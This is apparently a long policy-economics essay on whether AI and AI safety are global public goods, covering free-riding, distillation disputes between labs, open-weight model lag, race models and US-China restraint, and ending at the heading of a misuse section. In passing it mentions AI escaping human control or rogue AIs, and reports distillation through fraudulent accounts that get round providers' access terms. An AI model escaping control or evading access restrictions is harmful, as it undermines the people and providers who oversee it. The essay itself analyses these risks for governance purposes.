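# AI as a global public good: free-riding, misuse and monopolisation in international AI development

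## What a global public good is, and which parts of AI are one

In economics, a public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically be kept from using. A global public good is one whose benefits cross borders and reach most of the world, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Over the past decade, and much more often since 2024, scientists, governments and international bodies have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI). Some apply it to the technology itself, some to the work of making it safe, and some to the way the world should govern it.

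Economists expect markets to supply too little of a public good, because whoever pays for it cannot charge everyone who benefits. People who call AI a global public good are therefore usually asking governments to fund something together, open it up or take joint control of it. Whether that request makes sense depends on which part of AI they mean. The phrase is used for things as different as a scientific paper, a data centre and the absence of a disaster.

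### Rival and excludable goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if use by one person leaves less for others, as with bread. It is excludable if someone can keep people from using it, as a cinema keeps out people without tickets. The lighthouse, whose beam reaches every ship, is the classic example of a good that is neither. Whiteside (2009) used it in a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*.

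The economist Paul Samuelson expressed rivalry mathematically in 1954. Let X be the total amount of a good, and x₁, x₂, … xₙ the amounts that n people consume. For a private good, the shares add up to the total, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X, so more for one person means less for another. For a public good, each person consumes the whole amount, so x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X. The equations don't cover excludability, which is the separate, practical question of whether anyone can stop a particular person from consuming the good.

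The two properties yield four kinds of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a report from researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutes, gives international examples of each. An oil reserve that straddles a border is a private good, both rival and excludable. A satellite network is a club good, because many can share it without loss but its operator can shut outsiders out. Ocean fish are a common-pool good, because anyone can catch them and every catch leaves fewer. A low risk of world war is a public good, because one country's safety from such a war takes nothing from another's, and no one can withhold it from a country that did nothing to secure it.

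Few real goods fit one category exactly. Anomaly (2009), in another review of *Why Cooperate?*, called pure public goods "quite rare" and added that impure ones usually suffer from the same problem, because each party has a reason to leave others to provide them. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?* (Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, 2024) points out that societies have repeatedly moved goods between the private and the public side. Nobody can fence off sunlight, but most private goods are private because of property rights, locks and laws, which people can change. Readers of Kaul and colleagues' earlier work most often asked who decides whether to make a good public or private, and for AI it is frequently a single company.

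### Sorting the parts of AI

AI developers train a model by applying algorithms, the methods for training and running it, to large amounts of data. This takes compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 in 2024. Others keep the weights on their own computers and offer hosted access, where users send requests over the internet and the owner can restrict or withdraw the service.

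Published algorithms are the easiest part of AI to classify, because openly available knowledge is about as close to a pure public good as anything people make. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A laboratory in Seoul can use the design without limiting its use by a laboratory in Paris, and Google cannot take the knowledge back from either. Google could have excluded others for a while by keeping the idea secret, and a patent can restrict what firms do with an idea even after publication.

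Chips are private goods. A cluster of 10,000 chips offers 240,000 chip-hours a day, and if one laboratory uses 200,000 of them, 40,000 remain for everybody else. The owner can refuse access to the cluster, and a government can ban the sale of chips abroad. The other inputs to AI work are also private goods. Blomquist and colleagues class computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as rival and excludable.

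Hosted access is a club good that can become congested. While the data centre has spare capacity, one more user doesn't reduce what the others get. When it is full, users wait or the owner rations requests, and the service becomes rival. It is always excludable, because the owner can refuse a customer, a company or a whole country. Even a free chatbot is a club good if its owner can close users' accounts. Similarly, a promise of free access for poor countries enlarges the club but doesn't make its benefits non-excludable.

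Downloadable weights are harder to classify. Like the algorithm, they can be copied at almost no cost without diminishing the original, so in Samuelson's notation every downloader has all of X. But their excludability changes on release. The owner can keep everyone out by guarding the file until then, but afterwards nobody can, including the owner. The developer may revise the licence, a website may delete its copy, and law-abiding firms may respect both, but the copies on other people's disks still work. Kaul and colleagues describe goods that societies have shifted in both directions between private and public. Weights can shift only from private to public, so whoever releases them makes that choice for everyone who comes after.

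Running the model requires enough chips to hold it in memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If a chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, a user needs ten chips just to hold the model, and more to serve more people. Two countries can therefore download the same file but differ greatly in how much they can use it. This gap could widen as models improve. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) considered an AI as good at AI research as the best people in a laboratory. Training it would take tens of thousands of chips. Its owner could then run as many copies in parallel as it had chips for, which could amount to hundreds of thousands of automated workers.

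Released weights are a public good even though using them requires private hardware, because all public goods need something private alongside them. A lighthouse is useless without a ship, yet economists still call it a public good. But ship-owners already have their ships, whereas users of a very large model must buy or rent chips to run it, and the chips may account for nearly the whole cost of using it. A small model that runs on a laptop people already own is close to the lighthouse case. Use of the largest models is mostly private, even when their weights are public.

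Safety research, meaning work on how to keep AI systems from causing accidents or serving harmful ends, divides similarly. The chips, money and scarce experts it uses are private goods. Its findings are knowledge, and once researchers publish them they are as public as a published algorithm. Blomquist and colleagues observe that even findings under intellectual-property protection tend to spread through the field in time, partly because researchers often post papers openly. This applies only to work that somebody eventually discloses. If a company never describes a test it runs, outsiders benefit only through the safer product, if at all. Some findings would also make AI more capable, which gives their owners a reason to keep them secret.

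The absence of an AI catastrophe is the purest public good of the six. If no AI system sets off a pandemic or escapes human control, everyone benefits fully, including countries that did nothing to prevent it. This would be a public good even if the danger were tiny, though it would then need little spending. Many researchers do not think the danger is tiny. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at at least 10%. Whether the good is global depends on how far the harm would reach. Preventing an AI failure that blacks out one country's power grid, for example, is a national public good.

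### The layers of AI safety

People who agree on the phrase "AI safety" may mean different things by it, such as the research, the institutions that apply it, or the prevention of disaster. Blomquist and colleagues compared four documents from 2024 and found a different public good in each. In a statement from Venice, Chinese and Western scientists focused on technical safety measures and their verification. The Manhattan Declaration, a text on inclusive scientific understanding of AI, focused on scientific knowledge. Chinese researchers, in a report released in Shanghai, named the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body named several things together, from knowledge to infrastructure.

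Blomquist and colleagues propose sorting the public goods in AI into three layers. The technical layer covers the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with evaluation tools and testing methods that developers can share without loss. Unlike clean air, these are human products that someone has to maintain. The knowledge layer covers scientific understanding, which benefits from wide participation, although the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer covers rules, best practices and plans for responding to incidents. One country can copy another's plan without depriving it of anything, but the trained officials who carry out the plan are a rival resource, and a country without them may be unable to make much use of it.

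The distinction between a core good and the tools for supplying it applies across the layers. In climate policy, the stable climate is the core good and an emissions treaty is a tool. The distinction is important for AI because a tool can be private while the good it serves is public. A government may keep its method for testing dangerous models secret, but the world is still safer if the method stops a disaster. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether scientific understanding is a public good in its own right or one of the tools, but it can be both, as medical knowledge is.

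The scheme is less convincing where it counts all of an AI system's reliability as a public good. Much of that reliability benefits paying customers. An accounting program that makes fewer errors is worth more to the firm that buys it, so its maker can charge for the improvement and has good reason to supply it. Reliability is a public good only insofar as it protects third parties, who neither buy the product nor consent to its risks, because the maker pays for that protection and they benefit without paying.

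### Barrett's five ways of supplying a global public good

A government that knows a good is public can infer that somebody may have to organise its supply, but not whose effort counts. Barrett (2007), an economist of natural resources, addressed that question in *Why Cooperate?* by dividing global public goods according to the kind of action that produces them. Wulfsohn (2016) reproduced Barrett's scheme and applied it to AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts. The table summarises the scheme.

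| Type | Supply depends on | Examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort of one country or coalition | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, except where coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
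| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers and for cars | No, once enough countries take part |

Three of the types differ in how countries' efforts combine. Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1. If the good depends on the single best effort, the world gets 9. If it depends on the total, the world gets 15. If it depends on the weakest link, the world gets 1, and the first country could double its effort without changing the result. Its money would do more good in the third country. Anomaly finds weakest-link goods the most interesting because they give rich states a selfish motive for helping fragile ones.

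Whether countries provide an aggregate-effort good can depend on the design of the treaty. Anomaly recounts Barrett's comparison of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Under Montreal, countries that stayed out or broke the rules faced trade sanctions once enough others had signed. Kyoto bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without contributing. Anomaly also gives a reason unrelated to treaty design, which is that ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not.

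Mutual restraint and coordination both involve countries acting alike, but countries are more tempted to break from mutual restraint. Once most countries measure time in the same way, a country that uses a different system hurts itself. A country that gives up nuclear weapons may still want them, and may fear that its neighbour has kept some.

Wulfsohn's essay is about "friendly AI", defined as safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) deployed for the benefit of humanity. It assumes that governments lead the development. They did not in 2016, and still did not in 2024, when Bengio described frontier AI as fully in private hands. On that assumption, Wulfsohn splits the problem into two parts. The technical part is how to give a superintelligent system acceptable values and keep it under control. Taken alone, this part calls for a single best effort, like asteroid defence, because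 one country could solve it for everyone and would have good reason to pay for the solution.

The other part is political. A government that controls a superintelligence might keep the benefits for its own country, or for its leader's allies, by building in values that favour them or by commanding the system directly. Preventing this requires mutual restraint from every country able to build one. Wulfsohn considered this political problem among the most worrying, and showed how it can make the technical problem harder to solve. If each government expects its rivals to seize the gains, each will hurry and may skip safety work it would otherwise have paid for.

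Wulfsohn thought a world government was unlikely to arrive in time and looked instead to treaties and norms. The model was the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, even in wars between a nuclear power and a state without nuclear weapons. But a nuclear explosion is impossible to hide, whereas a government could quietly tilt an AI system's values towards its friends. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty. Restraint may also not be enough. The owner of a very profitable technology could end up with most of the profit without seizing anything, and spreading the gains would require action, such as payments or grants of access.

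Blomquist and colleagues used three of Barrett's types but arrived at a different emphasis. They too treat basic technical advances, such as methods for formally verifying software, as best-effort goods. They consider common standards for assessing safety an aggregate effort, which developers could undermine by moving to countries with laxer rules. They also see a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone. The comparison with asteroids leaves out this last problem. Deflecting an asteroid removes the danger for everyone, but discovering how to build a safe superintelligence protects the world only from developers who use the discovery. A single best effort is enough to make the discovery, but every developer, including the most careless, has to use it.

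### Three different claims

Separating the parts of AI also lets us distinguish three claims: that AI is a public good, that AI safety is one, and that the world ought to manage AI as one.

The first claim, that AI technologies are themselves global public goods, has fewer committed defenders than its familiarity suggests. Blomquist and colleagues report that some people hold this view because AI could help with climate change, public health and development, and they cite a 2020 article by Jon Truby on AI and the UN's development goals. They also describe the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed in September 2024, as an effort to promote AI as a "global public good". But in the passage they quote, the signatories commit to AI systems "that are beneficial to humanity", and in their own comparison Blomquist and colleagues identify scientific knowledge as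 the good that the declaration is about.

Being useful to humanity does not make AI a public good. Bread and insulin are useful too, and both are rival and excludable. An AI system may help chemists discover a drug, and the published formula will be a public good, but the system runs on chips that somebody owns, and the chemists use it through an account that somebody can close. Published algorithms and released model weights are public goods, but hosted models and chips are not. Companies sell access to AI, and a lot of money has gone into building it. If AI as a whole were a public good, its makers could not charge for it, private investors would neglect it, and the natural remedy would be public funding to produce more.

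The second claim, that AI safety is a global public good, is much better supported. Its best-known statement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the September 2024 meeting in Venice to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war. The Venice participants wrote that the global nature of the risks made it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". They recommended emergency-preparedness agreements, a framework in which developers give assurances of safety, and funds for independent research on safety and verification. Blomquist and colleagues argue more cautiously that some knowledge, capabilities and resources in AI safety have the two defining properties, and that AI safety might therefore be *framed*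 as a global public good.

If the claim is true, individual developers and states will spend too little on safety, since much of that spending protects others, and there is a case for joint funding and for minimum standards everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues warn that this view could weaken accountability. At present, people can reasonably hold the companies and states at the frontier responsible for making their systems safe. Once safety is seen as a good that everyone shares, responsibility for it may spread to everyone too, and those best able to act may feel less responsible. The economics of public goods does not require that result. Barrett's scheme classifies these goods by whose effort counts, and for a danger that begins in a handful of laboratories, that can be the effort of those laboratories.

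Bengio is the most prominent advocate of the third claim. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, argues that transformative AI brings three new kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors could use it to cause destructive chaos, strong actors could use it to concentrate power in their own hands, and people could lose control to rogue AIs. Bengio argues that societies will flourish alongside the technology only if they recognise that the risks are global and manage transformative AI as a global public good. The essay appeared in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), which uses "transformative" to describe AI that could bring economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but faster and wider. Bengio had made the same appeal in talks that year, writing on one slide that AGI (artificial general intelligence, able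 to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do) "should be a global public good" because markets and national competition cannot manage it alone. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, recorded a similar call in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

The essay's title could be read as making the first claim, which helps explain why people confuse the two. The summary and the slide recommend a way to manage AI, which is different from describing what AI is. Many cities run tap water as a public service, but the water is still rival and the city can still cut off the supply. If anything, saying that AI "should be" a public good implies that it is not one yet.

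Two of Bengio's three risks depend on who has access to AI. Strong actors can use AI to concentrate power only if it is excludable, meaning they can keep others from having it. Weak actors can use it to cause chaos only if nobody keeps dangerous systems from them. Preventing both requires the ability to give access to some and deny it to others, so managing AI "as a global public good" in Bengio's sense relies on excluding some actors, which a true public good would not allow. Bengio's 2024 proposal accordingly called for non-profit laboratories in several countries, under multilateral governance, with tight security for the most advanced models.

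The third claim is coherent in an older sense of "public". Kaul and colleagues recall that the Romans used *res publica*, public things, for matters that concerned everyone, and they urge that people affected by a global good should have a say in decisions about it. An advanced AI system can be public in that sense even if access to its weights is tightly restricted. The claim is then about who decides and who benefits, and it needs a separate political or moral argument. Anomaly writes in a review that the public-goods framework is appealing because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and that Barrett overstretched it by including outcomes that are desirable only on some moral theory. Avoiding an AI catastrophe fits that framework, but joint control of the most powerful AI fits less easily, since the country or company in the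 lead would have to give something up and may not agree that the world is better for it.

The difference also determines which danger goes with which part of AI. Free-riding is chiefly a problem for safety, which benefits even those who did not contribute to it. Misuse is hardest to stop once model weights are public. Monopolisation threatens chips and hosted models, which were never public goods, and anyone who assumes that AI as a whole is a public good is likely to overlook this danger.

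## Free-riding: who benefits from what others pay for

Suppose ten states set up a project to make AI safer, and each chooses how much to pay. Every unit of money paid creates 3 units of benefit, which the ten states share equally whether or not they paid. The project is therefore well worthwhile for the group, but a state that pays 1 unit gets back only a tenth of the 3 units, or 0.3, and loses 0.7.

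If all ten states pay 1 unit, the project creates 30 units and each state receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one state drops out, the other nine create 27 units and everyone receives 2.7. Each of the nine payers then gains 1.7, while the dropout gains 2.7. Whatever the others do, a state is 0.7 units better off if it keeps its money. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and each forgoes the 2 units it could have gained.

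A state that considers only its own gain pays when it receives more than a third of the benefit, because each unit paid produces 3 units of benefit in total. Suppose one state receives 40% of the benefit and the other nine split the remaining 60% equally. The large state gets back 1.2 for each unit it pays, so it pays even if no other state does. Each of the others then receives 0.2 without paying, which is the same as the large state's net gain.

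Even then the project is too small. Real research yields less as spending rises, and the large state stops once an extra unit of spending creates less than 2.5 units of benefit, because its 40% share is then worth less than the unit it spends. The ten states together would gain from continuing until an extra unit of spending created only 1 unit of benefit.

### Small members and large ones

In a 1965 book on collective action, the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to supply it even if it has to pay for all of it. The ten states become such a group once one of them takes 40%. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be such members in AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. Other countries would also benefit. But great powers acting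 separately may also speed up the race between them, which would cancel some of the good they do.

Olson also argued that small members exploit large ones, meaning that whoever values a public good most tends to carry a disproportionate share of its cost (Shimizu, 2015, *Economics of Alliances*). In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) extended this to military alliances and other international organisations. They concluded that members would spend too little in total and that the larger ones would pay more than their proportional share, and supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations.

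*International Alliances*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Georgia, reports that in 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product (GNP) on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. By these figures, the United States had about 60% of the 14 listed NATO members' combined GNP and paid about 71% of their defence spending. The link between the size of an economy and its rate of defence spending is loose, however. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest rate, 7.7%, at a time when it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. Defence budgets include spending on an ally's own aims, so they overstate what it contributes to the alliance. A company's or government's AI safety budget would need the same correction before anyone used it to rank contributors.

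Even when two members of a group could each pay alone, it is not guaranteed that either will. Another set of notes, the University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, describes two countries that each receive a benefit B if either of them defends their region, at a cost C that they split if both do. If C is 10 and B is 12, each gains 7 when they split the cost, but if one pays alone it gains 2 and the other gains 12. Each would rather pay alone than leave the region undefended, but would much prefer that the other paid. If B is only 8, neither will pay alone, although splitting the cost would leave each with 3. The United States and China can both afford a large programme of safety research, but each could still wait, hoping the other will publish first.

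### When the powerful ride on everyone else

Olson's claim seems to clash with a common worry about AI, that the leading countries will get most of the benefit from what everyone else helps to build. In the invented project, each state's share was fixed, but with a free model it depends on what the state already owns. Suppose two countries download the same free model, and each running copy needs ten chips. A country with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 copies, while one with 100 chips can run ten. If every copy does equally valuable work, the first country gets 99.9% of their combined benefit. It probably also has more engineers to adapt the model and more firms with customers who will buy the results.

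This affects how members' dues should be set. Suppose ten states each pay 1 unit to build such a model, it creates 30 units of benefit, and the state with the most chips captures 90% of them. That state receives 27 units, while the other nine receive a third of a unit each and so lose two thirds of what they paid. Compulsory equal dues are an obvious remedy for free-riding, but here they would leave nine of the ten members worse off than if the project had never existed. If dues were proportional to benefits, the largest user would pay 9 of the 10 units and every member would receive three times what it paid.

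The two claims are compatible. A state that captures 90% of the benefit has a strong incentive to build the model itself if nobody else will, as Olson's argument predicts. It can free-ride only when somebody else has already paid or is sure to. In AI that happens often, because universities publish research and companies release open-weight models for their own reasons. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital, reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Many of the beneficiaries are Western companies.

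The gap in resources can be very wide. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A country's total would include many more companies, but a free model is worth more to a firm with Anthropic's chips than to one with a tenth as many.

A joint project could enforce dues for the output it hosts by cutting off members who stop paying. It can't exclude anyone from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe, which is a public good, so dues for the work that reduces this risk would be harder to collect.

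### Published research

Once a non-rival good such as a published safety test exists, people who use it without contributing leave no one else worse off. That is a good reason not to pursue every one of them.

Free-riding does harm by leaving useful work undone. Say a new test would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of ten laboratories. Together they would gain $40 million, but no single laboratory will spend $10 million to get $4 million. If each waits for another to go first, the test is never developed and the ten miss out on a net gain of $30 million. Blomquist and colleagues also see the problem as companies and states investing too little because they expect to benefit from others' investments.

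Keeping the test secret and selling it would bring in money, but any laboratory that didn't buy it would go without something it could have used without leaving less for anyone else. This is why governments pay for much basic research and then let everyone read it. Safety tests are good candidates for the same treatment, unless a test's details would help people build something dangerous.

### Distillation

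Model outputs are a harder case than published research because their owners sell them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

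The US government has taken the companies' side. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had significantly cut the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

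Complaints about distillation often mix free-riding with fraud. A distiller who pays for each query covers the cost of running the model, and perhaps a little more, but gets training material that is valuable only because of the owner's research. That is close to free-riding. Opening false accounts to get around a ban is more like entering a cinema without a ticket, since the owner offered the service only to certain customers on certain terms. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, makes the same distinction and argues that Washington should punish the fraud but leave distillation itself alone. Fedasiuk adds that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. The owner of a hosted model can keep people from using the service much more easily than it can keep them from learning from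 its answers.

A broad ban on distillation would also hurt people whom nobody accuses of abuse. *The distillation panic*, from Interconnects, accepts that some Chinese laboratories abuse their access but objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because academics and ordinary businesses also depend on the technique. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, whom LawAI quotes, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

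Sources disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress is due to distillation. The agencies consider it the core of the developers' work, but Fedasiuk points out that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a score. Moonshot developed its own methods for running swarms of AI agents. On this account, stopping illicit distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, similarly argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

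The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model gained from the distilled data. Even at 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, a small amount beside the trillions on which developers train a large model. But a model can learn far more from a worked solution to a difficult problem than from an equal length of ordinary web text. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data.

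### The three-month gap

If companies can copy one another's progress cheaply, free open-weight models should stay close behind paid closed ones, and they do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

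Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cyber skills. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore look closer to the frontier on well-known tests than they are in unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

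By this estimate, anyone with enough chips can free-ride on others' research by running a model roughly as good as the best paid models were a few months earlier. A company that spends heavily to reach the frontier therefore has only a few months to charge for a clearly better model, and investors may eventually spend less if that period shrinks further.

A three-month lag does not establish how the followers caught up. They could have used distillation, read published papers, hired people, or developed the same ideas independently. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on its own very large supply of chips, was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, whereas DeepSeek's R1, which the US agencies say relied on distillation, was 130 days behind. A short gap is thus poor evidence of copying. Companies that release their weights also let others benefit from their work, so even if Moonshot free-rode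 on Anthropic's research to build Kimi, everyone who downloads Kimi can free-ride on Moonshot's.

### Safety work in a race

In the invented project, a state that stayed out gained only the money it kept. A developer that skips safety work in a race saves money and also gets ahead of its rivals, while a careful developer pays for the work and falls behind. An open letter of March 2023 called for laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI Has a 'Free Rider' Problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued that firms that ignored the letter would pull ahead and later benefit from the safer development the pause had made possible.

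*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each can deploy early or wait until it understands the technology better. More powerful versions of the technology are more likely both to win the race and to cause the disaster.

In a much simplified version of the reasoning, a disaster does a state 1 unit of harm and losing the race does it e units, where e is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the state fears its rival's victory. A state that is behind expects to lose if it waits. If it gambles on a risky version, it has a chance p of winning, which avoids the harm e, and a chance d of causing a disaster, which does 1 − e more harm than losing. It gambles when p × e is greater than d × (1 − e).

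If the chance of disaster is 10% and e is 0.5, the state gambles when its chance of winning is above 10%. A capable laggard with a 20% chance therefore gambles, but a weak one with a 2% chance does not. If e is only 0.2, because the rivals dislike each other but could tolerate defeat, the chance of winning must exceed 40%, so the capable laggard does not gamble either.

Stafford and colleagues therefore give no single answer on whether closely matched rivals are more dangerous. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard cuts corners only if it catches up, so a narrowing gap increases the danger. When enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners to get ahead. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it can match its rival with a version it understands better. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises the paper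 as a warning about closely matched competitors, but omits the condition that determines whether they are dangerous.

A second result is that some safety work can increase the risk of disaster. With e still at 0.5 and the laggard's chance of winning still at 20%, the laggard waits if the chance of disaster is 30%, so it poses no risk. If safety researchers then reduce the chance to 10%, the laggard deploys, and the risk to the world rises from zero to 10%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If the researchers had reduced the chance to 1%, the laggard would still have deployed, but the risk would have been only 1%. Small safety advances therefore call for more caution than large ones when sharing with a rival who is holding back.

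*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence too. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. Governments, unlike the participants, have advisers, domestic rivals and much more to lose, but the result is still consistent with the idea that those who fall behind take more risks.

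### Can the United States and China both hold back?

Mutual restraint depends on what each state would do if it were certain that the other would hold back. Suppose each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that holds back alone gets 0. If a state that races alone gets 5, racing is better whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a state that races alone gets only 3, each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

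Analysts disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition between the two countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares the competition to a stag hunt. Martin and Kelly (2026) make the most direct case for restraint in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the website Just Security in November. They argue that mutual restraint in frontier development is the rational choice for each state, and add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

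The second part of their argument supports the first. Even in a stag hunt, holding back is a mistake if the other side races. With the payoffs above, a state should hold back only if it believes the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than two thirds. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues similarly, without numbers, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. Inspections can provide that confidence when the two sides don't trust each other.

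In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if the game is repeated. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 in the first year, but once inspectors catch it and the rival resumes racing, it gets 2 instead of 4 every year after that. Cheating therefore loses more than it gains for any government that looks more than a year ahead. This argument fails if a one-year head start would be decisive, because the cheater would face no later retaliation. People therefore have more reason to accept it if they expect gradual gains from AI than if they expect a sudden and permanent advantage.

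The equal payoffs are also a simplification. If two states stop where they are, one will still be ahead, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently second. If holding back were worth 4 to the leader but only 1 to the follower, the follower would rather race and get 2. The leader might compensate the follower by offering access to its technology, but *IAEA Solution* (2022) finds that such a trade works only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

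### Whose duty is safety?

Calling someone a free-rider assumes that they owed something. Concluding that everyone owes a share of AI safety because it is a global public good risks the loss of accountability that Blomquist and colleagues call the "dilution of responsibility". Each party's share of the duty looks small, and after an accident no one in particular has failed. A leading developer can excuse its own neglect by pointing to others who have not contributed, and can present the testing of its own products as a gift to the world.

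A country that uses AI models but funds no safety research may be free-riding less than its critics suppose, if it also creates almost none of the risk. Clean water is a public good for towns downstream of a chemical plant, but nobody calls the towns free-riders for not helping to pay for treating the plant's waste.

The contribution game leaves this out, because none of the ten states causes the problem that their project solves. Suppose instead that a laboratory in one state causes the whole problem and must by law compensate everyone it harms. Each unit it spends on prevention then saves it the full 3 units of damage. Its share under the earlier rule is 100%, so it pays for prevention without any dues or treaty. But no company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, and courts in one country have little power over a laboratory in another.

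Blomquist and colleagues prefer to begin with national and regional rules and build international ones on top of them. Nuclear safety developed this way. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station led first to improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar course. This sequence keeps responsibilities clear, but in all three fields accidents prompted much of the progress. Relying on accidents is tolerable when the first one is local, but much less so for an AI system whose first serious failure could cross borders within hours.

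Joint funding suits safety work that has no obvious owner, such as basic research into how AI systems reason, or training regulators in countries that have none. Whoever builds a particular model is responsible for making it safe before release, even if they have paid into the common fund.

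## Misuse: the danger of sharing what cannot be recalled

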